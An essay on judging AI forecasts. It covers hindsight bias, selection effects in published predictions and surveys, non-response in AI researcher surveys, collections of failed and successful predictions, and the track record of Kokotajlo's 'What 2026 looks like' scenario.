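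Tetlock also ran a forecasting project for almost twenty years. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* reports that many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to actual outcomes than they had. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. They also changed their minds more after surprises, by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

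Misremembering may be one reason people learn so little from surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and remembered having said 50%. This person might decide to prepare better for events that seem 50% likely, and then be unprepared again for one that seems 30% likely. If they had seen the correct number, they would have had a reason to take 30% chances more seriously.

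### When a successful prediction is a bad sign

Tetlock found that the more famous an expert was, the less accurate their forecasts were. *Superforecasting* attributes this to editors and producers looking for hedgehogs, who tell simple, clear stories but forecast poorly. An audience that looked only for correct predictions could also go wrong. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement.

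They argue that because extreme outcomes are rare, evidence that seems to point to one is usually misleading, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions. When an extreme event does occur, these people are therefore more likely to have predicted it.

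Suppose a company launches 100 products and five become bestsellers. Early reviews are enthusiastic for four of the five bestsellers, but also for 19 of the other 95 products, so a product with enthusiastic reviews has only a 4 in 23 chance, or 17%, of becoming a bestseller. Two forecasters read these reviews. The cautious one understands the odds, never predicts a bestseller, and is right about 95 products. The other overreacts, predicts a bestseller whenever the reviews are enthusiastic, and is right about only 80. Yet the overreacting forecaster correctly predicted four of the five bestsellers, while the cautious one predicted none.

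Denrell and Fang's two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that personality seemed to drive wild predictions in the laboratory, while commentators also have incentives to be bold, such as television ratings. According to the summary printed with the interview, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, but others remembered them for their successes.

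The real-world data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, describes the data as three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

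One analyst in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before this success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Denrell uses the case as an illustration, and because he picked it for its outcome, it can't be much more than that.

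A critical post on the finance site Daily Speculations describes the measure in more detail. The data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Denrell and Fang calculated how often each analyst made a forecast that far from the average when the outcome was also extreme. The correlation between this measure and an analyst's average error was 0.53, so analysts who did better on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, though there were many exceptions.

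The post objects that three years is short and that the researchers could have chosen a start date that suited their argument. It offers no evidence that they did, but the short period is still a weakness. Every analyst was forecasting the same inflation and interest rates, so a few unexpected quarters could account for most of the extreme outcomes. Someone who always forecast high inflation would have been right in all of those quarters.

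Its other objection is that the correlation is built in, because people who often forecast far from the average will have larger errors. That is true if the average is usually about right, but it is also Denrell and Fang's point. A reader who hears only about the successful calls doesn't see those errors.

An "extreme" outcome in the survey could also be fairly modest. If the average prediction for inflation is 2.5%, an outcome of just over 3% is more than 20% above it. Predicting that is very different from predicting a technology that most experts consider impossible. Denrell and Fang's model covers more dramatic events, but the survey did not test it on them.

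People can also judge sceptics unfairly by starting from the outcome. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles would fail. They probably had sensible reasons, given what anyone knew then, but others dug up their remarks after the musicians became famous. Nobody has a similar reason to look for correct predictions that other singers would fail.

### Early believers in fast AI progress

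Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. Whether this is true of people who predicted rapid AI progress depends on who makes bold predictions and why. In the product example, a third forecaster might have better information than the reviews and wrongly predict a bestseller only once.

| Forecaster | Bestsellers called | False alarms | Correct out of 100 |
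|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Overreacting | 4 of 5 | 19 | 80 |
| Well informed | 4 of 5 | 1 | 98 |

The overreacting and the well-informed forecaster each correctly predicted four bestsellers, so we can't distinguish them by their successes. If there are ten overreacting forecasters for every well-informed one, ten out of eleven people celebrated for predicting a bestseller will be overreacting. If the ratio is reversed, most of them will deserve the praise. We can distinguish the two by their false alarms, because the overreacting forecaster had 19 and the well-informed one had 1, but false alarms are the forecasts most likely to be missing from an AI track record.

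It also helps to know how many bold predictions someone made. A person who picked five of the 100 products at random would have only about a 2% chance of naming two or more bestsellers. Two successes out of five predictions would therefore be fair evidence of skill, unless many other people had been guessing too. Two out of 23 would be weak evidence.

The survey result also depends on the crowd being roughly right. The other analysts' average error of 17.4% was smaller than the 20% gap that counted as extreme, so analysts who strayed far from the average usually did worse. AI may be different, because if Todd is right that almost everyone underestimated recent progress, outcomes kept landing on the same side of the average forecast. Someone who expected faster progress than the crowd would have been right repeatedly, either through skill or through general enthusiasm for AI in a period when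 progress happened to be fast. Those successes would not look like the scattered overreactions in Denrell and Fang's model.

Repeated success is weaker evidence than it seems if all the predictions follow from one belief. Someone convinced that larger models would keep improving might have predicted advances in coding, mathematics and translation. If all three predictions came true, that would be closer to one successful bet than to three. The belief may still have been well founded, and an argument written at the time would help show whether it was. A forecaster who had measured a trend and extended it has a better case than one who, like Sohn, generalised from a single company.

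The most useful test would use dated questions about AI developments, some of which came faster than the crowd expected and some slower. An enthusiast who always predicted rapid progress would do well on the fast developments and badly on the slow ones, while a forecaster with a better understanding of AI should beat the crowd on both. The test would have to include every bold prediction the forecaster made in the period, and the same forecaster should then answer new questions. These would be especially informative once the crowd had raised its own expectations, because general optimism would no longer set the forecaster apart.

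Evaluators also need a simple rule to compare forecasters with. The statistician Nate Silver won wide praise for correctly predicting all fifty states in the 2012 US presidential election. *Superforecasting* points out that someone who predicted no change from 2008 would have got 48 of them right. Denrell considers Silver a good forecaster, and the comparison doesn't refute that, but Silver beat the rule in only two states. For AI, a suitable rule might be that last year's rate of improvement on a benchmark will continue. An early believer who did no better than this may have been right about AI, but their record doesn't show more skill than extending a trend line requires.

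### How often AI forecasters misremember

These experiments can't show how often people who forecast AI misremember what they expected. The Nixon study tested students who had little reason to care about their answers. AI forecasters may have defended a position for years. Repeating it might help them remember it accurately, but it might also give them a stronger motive to remember having been right. Some can look up the forecasts they wrote down, but they can't do this for expectations they kept to themselves.

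Tetlock's procedure could supply the missing figure. Organisers of past AI surveys who kept each person's answers could contact the same people, remind them of the questions, ask them to recall their answers and then show them the originals. They would need to ask about developments that did not happen as well as those that did. They would also need to compare the original forecasts of people who replied with those of people who did not, because researchers who remember having been wrong may be less willing to take part.

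## Public AI predictions compared with surveys

Most people who have a view on when AI will match human abilities never publish it, and those who do may not be typical. Surveys help check this because their organisers ask everyone on a list. By comparing the two, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, roughly estimated that public predictions put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. But surveys also miss many people. When researchers sent one to more than 18,000 AI authors in 2023, 85% did not take part.

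### Why people publish early dates more often

People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. AI Impacts gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't match the balance of opinion. Someone who expects human-level AI at an unremarkable date has little to write about. This alone would favour both very early and very late dates. But someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying book.

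Collectors can add to the imbalance by overlooking reverse predictions. For example, they credited Kurzweil with a prediction for his bet about the Turing test but left out Kapor, who bet against him. The same dataset contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently had to choose between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded only the first answer as a prediction. If the question had been about 40 years, the dataset would have contained several predictions of 40 years instead.

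The year a book is about can distort the record of forecasts even if collectors make no mistakes. AI Impacts gives the example of ten authors who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. If they all wrote about 2050, only the five who expect it by then would mention it, and their forecasts would centre on the 2020s. If they wrote about 2080, eight would mention it, and their forecasts would centre on about 2040. The median published forecast would be about fifteen years later, even though no author had changed their mind.

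Surveys should suffer less from these problems. Answering takes a few minutes and is usually anonymous, so people don't need a striking opinion or a message to promote to take part. They mostly decide whether to respond before they see the questions. The organisers also record a prediction of AI after 2080 like any other answer.

### The MIRI dataset

AI Impacts tested this with a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the 95 predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala analysed them. Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which they gave a 50% likelihood. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint of 15 years or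 a deadline of 30. He also included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later clean-up that removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some data collected in a biased way. The editors also added a few missing predictions. This left 65 predictions. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's reading of the wording. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037. The seven-year difference between the two readings is nearly as large as the gap that AI Impacts was trying to measure.

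It compared seven groups of survey respondents with similar people in the dataset. Three were mixed, and their median dates fell within the range for comparable public statements. The other four showed a definite difference. "AGI researchers" work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities.

| Survey | Median date in survey | Median date in similar people's statements | Survey later by |
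|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years |
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years |

These differences are less reliable than they look. Kruel's interviews are also in the MIRI dataset, so the first two rows partly compare his interviewees with themselves, which probably makes the gap look smaller. The 23-year difference depends on a median of 2062 for people whom AI Impacts classed as "other". The same page gives a median of 2101 for this group's predictions since 2000, though it is based on only six predictions. Compared with that median, the Bainbridge survey's date would be 16 years earlier instead of 23 years later.

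Some public statements may also be recorded with later dates than their authors expect. If an interviewer asks whether AI will exist in 2060, someone who expects it in 2030 will say yes, and AI Impacts will record 2060. This would hide part of the gap.

AI Impacts describes the overall difference as "less than a decade" in one place and "on the order of a decade" in another. It also gives a range of 0 to 2 decades and calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous". Armstrong and Sotala had found a difference in the same direction, but they compared a 1973 survey with statements made largely in recent decades, so changing opinion could explain it. Public statements are probably somewhat early, since there are good reasons to expect this and most of the comparisons agree, but there is too little data to show by how much.

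"Early" here means earlier than the dates similar people privately expect, and an early date may still be a good forecast. If Todd is right that almost everyone underestimated recent progress, people who published early dates may turn out to be more accurate than colleagues who published none.

### Optimists who enter the field

Comparing similar people can't reveal a bias they all share. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. A survey of AGI researchers would then produce early dates even if they all answered. Among predictions in the MIRI dataset made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

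AI Impacts thinks this bias could amount to decades, more than it estimates for the effect of publication. The bias matters for surveys too, because 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers. But AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers may also have expected human-level AI sooner because they knew more about it. The groups were small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. It would help to ask students, before they choose a field, when they expect human-level AI, and then see who goes into AI.

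The choice of group matters in any survey of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Müller and Bostrom approached groups with very different leanings. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and many of its members were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Other groups were the members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The combined median depends partly on how many people from each group reply.

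### Three groups behind most of the predictions

The MIRI dataset also draws on a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, sorted the dataset's 65 predictions by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971, 18 from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, and 23 from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups account for 46 of the 65 predictions, about 70%. Muehlhauser lists 29 more as "other", but that would bring the total to 75, so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19.

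The way people searched for predictions may explain some of this. MIRI's contractors assembled the original collection, and MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser found several suitable predictions that the dataset lacked, and thinks searchers from another community, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set.

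The dataset contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Muehlhauser's impression is that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because earlier optimistic predictions had visibly failed. Averaging the three predicted dates would reveal almost nothing about what most AI researchers expected in those two decades.

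A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence gives some idea of what researchers thought but seldom published. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. By contrast, all six pre-1980 predictions in the MIRI dataset gave timelines of less than 30 years.

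At most 59% of the scientists surveyed expected human-level AI within 30 years. If we picked six of them at random, the chance that all six expected this would be at most 4%. The six public predictions from the period therefore look unusually optimistic. However, five of them were made before 1971, and enthusiasm may have declined by the time of the survey.

Most early papers on AI gave no timescale. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have been less motivated to write about one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future". He gave no year, so nobody can score this forecast or add it to a dataset of dates. Shannon also described a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed many computer scientists according to how far they believed machines could think. The chart would be a valuable record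 of unpublished opinions, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy.

### The forecast Minsky denied making

A person's track record can also include a forecast they never made. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and commonly said it would take 15 years.

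Minsky denied saying it. Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted mention a written rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months, but according to one of the histories it could barely manage a straight corridor.

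This is good evidence that Darrach was unreliable, but it doesn't prove that he invented the quotation. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal and asks whether anyone still has a copy. Minsky later recalled having agreed with another AI pioneer, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, after the three-to-eight-year forecast had failed. The experiments on hindsight show that people's memories of their forecasts can shift a lot once they know the outcome.

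In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", so he would still count as a bold forecaster without the *Life* quotation. But that quotation is one of the most commonly cited examples of early hype, and if Darrach made it up, people are counting a failed forecast that Minsky never made. The forecast of "four to 400 years", which Minsky remembered believing, would be nearly impossible to score because in 1970 it meant any time from 1974 to 2370.

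Other early forecasts are quoted without their context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a failed prediction of human-level AI. In the same passage, though, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving or face-to-face service. Muehlhauser thinks it is unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

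### People who do not answer surveys

Surveys avoid misquotation, but their results can be skewed by who doesn't reply. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

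The survey is missing answers from 85% of the people invited. If half the respondents expect human-level AI before some date, the share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The results represent the whole group only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

The organisers tried to make this more likely by describing the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress". They also sent at least four reminders and offered $50, which gave people without strong opinions about AI a reason to answer. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. Most people who began the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

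The researchers compared public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and those in Asia at 84%. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with forecasts of human-level AI, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

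The lower response rate probably has little effect on the overall forecast. About 39% of the respondents in that comparison had studied in Asia. If people who had studied there responded at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of everyone invited. Weighting their answers at 46% instead of 39% would make the average date less than a year earlier.

These checks cover only traits that outsiders can look up. Two people with the same employer, age and nationality may still expect AI at very different times, and only one may care enough to answer. Grace and colleagues point out that just 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey can't have consisted mainly of enthusiasts. But that figure doesn't measure how many people ignored the invitation because they considered such forecasts worthless.

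AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an attempt to find out whether people's opinions about AI affected their decision to take the survey. In 2024 the organisers gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take it. Only 12 replied, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI, such as wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve replies are far too few to represent the tens of thousands of people invited, and some who said they were too busy might have found time for a subject that worried them more. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change.

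When people know the topic in advance, the effect of self-selection can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University about the risk that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of that risk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question was about risk, not dates. The two surveys also differed in wording and timing, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

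AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the next survey in the series, reports that respondents in 2024 expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought". If "tens of thousands" of invitations means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%, about half the previous year's rate. Part of any change in the forecasts could therefore come from a change in who answered.

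*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample but an even lower response rate. In 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4%. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

They also object to asking researchers for forecasts because, they argue, it treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how much they disagree. The objection has some merit. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is far larger than any bias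 AI Impacts found in public statements. But if organisers stop asking for forecasts, there will be no survey forecasts to compare with what happens.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named a threat to human existence. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Both results could be right, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about misinformation. But the first survey alone would not have shown how many researchers took the risk seriously. Public predictions have the same weakness, since people volunteer only some of what they expect.

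### Jessica Taylor's yearly list

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions and grades those that have come due. In the latest edition, Taylor graded 11 predictions about 2025, judging one correct, one partly correct and nine false or mostly false. Eight of the nine overestimated progress. The ninth was Taylor's own prediction that AI would still fail a certain kind of word puzzle.

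Only one prediction was fully correct, a hit rate of 9%. This rate is not good evidence that people who follow AI are nearly always wrong. Taylor calls the collection a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. A preference for specific, near-term predictions, which Taylor can grade sooner, may strengthen this effect.

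Nine of the 11 predictions were that something would happen, and only two were that something would not. The one correct entry was among those two. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Many other people presumably doubted another entry's prediction that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, but few would have thought their doubt worth posting. If Taylor could have included everyone who doubted the nine developments, most of the entries would have been correct.

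The grades also leave out the probabilities in some forecasts. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor marked this false. A calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should fail 40% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence against McLau.

A reader caught another kind of error in Taylor's list, which attributed a prediction for 2035 to the research group Forethought. The reader pointed out that Forethought was describing the ten years after AI became powerful enough to transform the economy, whenever that might be. Taylor replaced the entry. Without the correction, someone could have marked Forethought wrong in 2035, even though its prediction had no fixed date.

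The collection's newer predictions, about 2026 and later, include more from sceptics. For example, Marcus expects humanoid household robots to remain "all demo and very little product". These predictions should make later editions more balanced, though they still come only from people who chose to speak publicly.

### Stock analysts who drop companies

Researchers have measured forecasters' silence more directly in the stock market, where companies' results become public whether or not anyone forecast them. *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who together covered 3,774 companies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information and to drop it when their information was unfavourable, so the bad news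 rarely appeared in their last report on the company.

Published forecasts can be too optimistic on average, even if each one is honest, when analysts stop covering companies they expect to do badly. Suppose an analyst follows ten companies and expects profits to rise by 10% at six of them and fall by 10% at the other four. The average expectation is a rise of 2%. If the analyst stops covering three of the four weak companies, the average of the published forecasts is a rise of about 7%.

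The companies' later results supported this explanation. Return on equity, which is profit relative to the shareholders' stake, was higher for companies that analysts had just added than for those they already covered. It was lower for those they dropped, and lower still for companies that no analyst in the sample covered. A lack of coverage was therefore a sign of lower profitability. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (Lee and So, 2016) later used analysts' choices about which companies to cover as a sign of how they expected those companies to perform.

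Analysts were also slower with bad news when they did publish it. The median gap between upgrades of a stock was 98 days, compared with 127 days between downgrades. McNichols suggests that good news is easier to sell, because any investor might buy a promising stock but only its current owners can act on advice to sell. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with companies that might become clients of their firm. McNichols speculates that they may pass on bad news to large investors by telephone, which would leave no public record of those forecasts.

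AI commentators may also drop a subject instead of publishing a gloomy forecast about it. Someone who loses faith in household robots, for instance, might stop writing about them. But most commentators don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they discuss, and some attract readers with bad news, so they may be more inclined to drop a subject when it is going well. We can't tell from the stock-market figures which tendency is stronger. McNichols and O'Brien could compare the companies analysts covered with those they ignored because a database listed both, but nobody has a comparable list of the AI developments each commentator has considered.

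## Famous hits, famous misses and feared events that did not happen

Readers usually judge AI forecasters from collections of striking cases, such as lists of failures, essays about people who were right, and old scenarios that came close to what happened. Even if every case is accurate, the collection can give the wrong idea of how often forecasters are right.

### A list of failures and a list of loud predictions

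The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, which the Living Library credits to Patrick Grady, has 37 records dating from 1958 to 2026. Its stated purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". Its *Methodology & scope* requires a forecast to come from someone with a recognisable role in AI, name a year or short window, and have a source. The forecast must also have failed or been retracted, or be prominent and still open.

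The Archive is good evidence that eminent people have repeatedly made confident, dated predictions about AI that proved wrong. Each failed entry gives the quotation, the deadline and the reason it failed, so a reader can check the verdict. But the Archive can't show how often such people are wrong, because it labels entries only "closed (falsified)" or "open" and has no label for a prediction that came true. In 1998, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. His entry stays open until 2033, and neither label will fit if he turns out to be right.

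It also collects mostly forecasts that overestimated AI. In all 17 closed entries for forecasts made up to 2017, the forecaster expected AI to do more by the deadline than it had done. Such lists include almost no one who wrongly said that AI would not do something. In one version of Keenable's list of missed deadlines, the only forecaster who was too pessimistic is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not play competent chess and then lost to a chess program in 1967.

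The Archive's editors set some of its deadlines themselves. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that people could probably automate any mental task needing less than a second of thought "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives this a deadline of 2021. For Mark Zuckerberg, it lists one of his company's goals for the next five to ten years, and a goal is a weaker claim than a forecast. It also includes the 1970 quotation that Minsky denied.

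The AI Forecast Ledger logs what its editors consider the "loudest" predictions about AI, whether they succeed or fail. By September 2026 it had 11, of which five had settled. The forecast about the mathematics medal was correct. The other four missed: the one about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Each entry has a grading rule and links to dated evidence, and two AI models check the settled verdicts without seeing the editors' answer. The six unsettled forecasts will be a fairer test because they were recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

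The five settled forecasts are weaker evidence. The history of the Hinton entry begins on 24 June 2026, five years after its deadline, and the other four deadlines fell in 2025. If the editors added the other four at about the same time, they already knew all five outcomes. Bold predictions are also more likely to become famous, and they probably fail more often than cautious ones. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

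Combining the lists doesn't solve the problem, because they share entries. Hinton's forecast appears in the Archive, the Ledger and Keenable's list, and Keenable cites the Archive as its source. A reader could count this one failed forecast three times. One version of Keenable's list includes "one representative falsified prediction per person", so someone with one miss and forty hits looks the same as someone with forty-one misses.

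The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows how much the selection rule can matter. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades all of them, so a prediction can't be left out because it failed. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The hit rate is 20% on the Ledger and zero on the Archive. The report's writers choose their own questions and grade their own work, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better forecasters than the people on the other lists.

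### The case that AI-risk thinkers have been right

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, draws a very different lesson from the one a reader might take from the Archive. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Most conversations were about the risks of AI. He wrote an article worrying that the movement was neglecting poor people and animals to focus on a technology that did not exist. He now says the article was a serious mistake.

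The essay makes a strong case. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People who thought AI might soon transform society had to rely largely on argument, and most mainstream institutions ignored them. Matthews had criticised them in print, so the reversal carries some weight. However, Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI risk.

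The essay also cites forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about what AI would do in 2025. Matthews judges them very accurate, except that they underestimated companies' revenue. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people found extreme. When Matthews wrote, the actual figure was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

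Matthews picked these examples after seeing how they turned out. The essay names three conference attendees whom Matthews remembers talking to, all of whom later became prominent in AI, but Matthews admits to not remembering everyone. Other attendees may have made the same career choice and achieved little. That possibility matters more for the claim that working on AI was a good bet for an individual than for the claim that AI would be important, because everyone at the conference who expected AI to be important was right, whatever happened to their careers.

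The result also depends on who is counted as part of the community. Matthews acknowledges that the "Extropians", an earlier group of futurists, did badly, but treats them as a separate case. Yudkowsky was involved with both groups. The Archive includes his 2001 guess that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Counting such forecasts would make the community's record look worse.

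The essay omits a large error in Cotra's record. In an earlier forecast, Cotra compared the computing power needed for advanced AI with estimates based on biology. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecast was close on spending and the cost of computing, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. This error made advanced AI seem further away than it was, which supports the view that people underestimated AI but is evidence against Cotra being unusually accurate.

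AI Prophecy Index (2025) would test Matthews's claim better, because it starts from forecasters instead of outcomes. It tracks 22 predictions by Aschenbrenner, 22 by the researcher Carl Shulman and 12 by Cotra. Its editors still had to decide whom to include and which statements to count as predictions. Most of the successes in the essay concern AI's capabilities and investment in it. The same people also feared that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and being right about investment is only indirect evidence about that risk.

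### A scenario that came close

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it was true and wrote a history of 2023, and so on to 2026. He aimed for the most realistic story he could manage and did not expect every detail to come true.

Collier (2026) went through the results with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with models that cost over $100 million to train and earned the money back within about a year. He described models writing "notes to self" before answering, which resembles what people now call chain of thought. For 2025 he expected developers to focus on "bureaucracies", in which several AI systems work together for longer, much as agents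 do today. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

He also got several things wrong. He expected a boom in chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological networks by 2026. Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years of his successes.

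*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored every prediction that its author could find for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

That makes 19 right out of 35, with nine partly right and seven wrong, though the page's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low. The grader considered all the wrong predictions more speculative than expert consensus at the time. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier counts it as a miss because some developers did.

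Even with the whole text available, it isn't clear how many predictions the scenario contains. The grader counted "The hype is building" as one. When the grader asked an AI model to extract predictions from the same text, the model found two that the grader had overlooked. The scenario also predicted that a popular post on LessWrong would turn out to be mostly AI-written. Collier and Kokotajlo decided that this had not happened because they would have remembered it. Their not remembering it is weak evidence that it didn't happen, especially as readers may not recognise AI writing.

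A scenario's dates can also differ from its author's forecast. While Kokotajlo and his colleagues were writing their later scenario, AI 2027, his median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept the story centred on 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. Other team members expected the explosion later. If it happened in 2029, a critic could call the scenario wrong, while a supporter could say it was close to what the team expected.

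### Other scenarios from the same project

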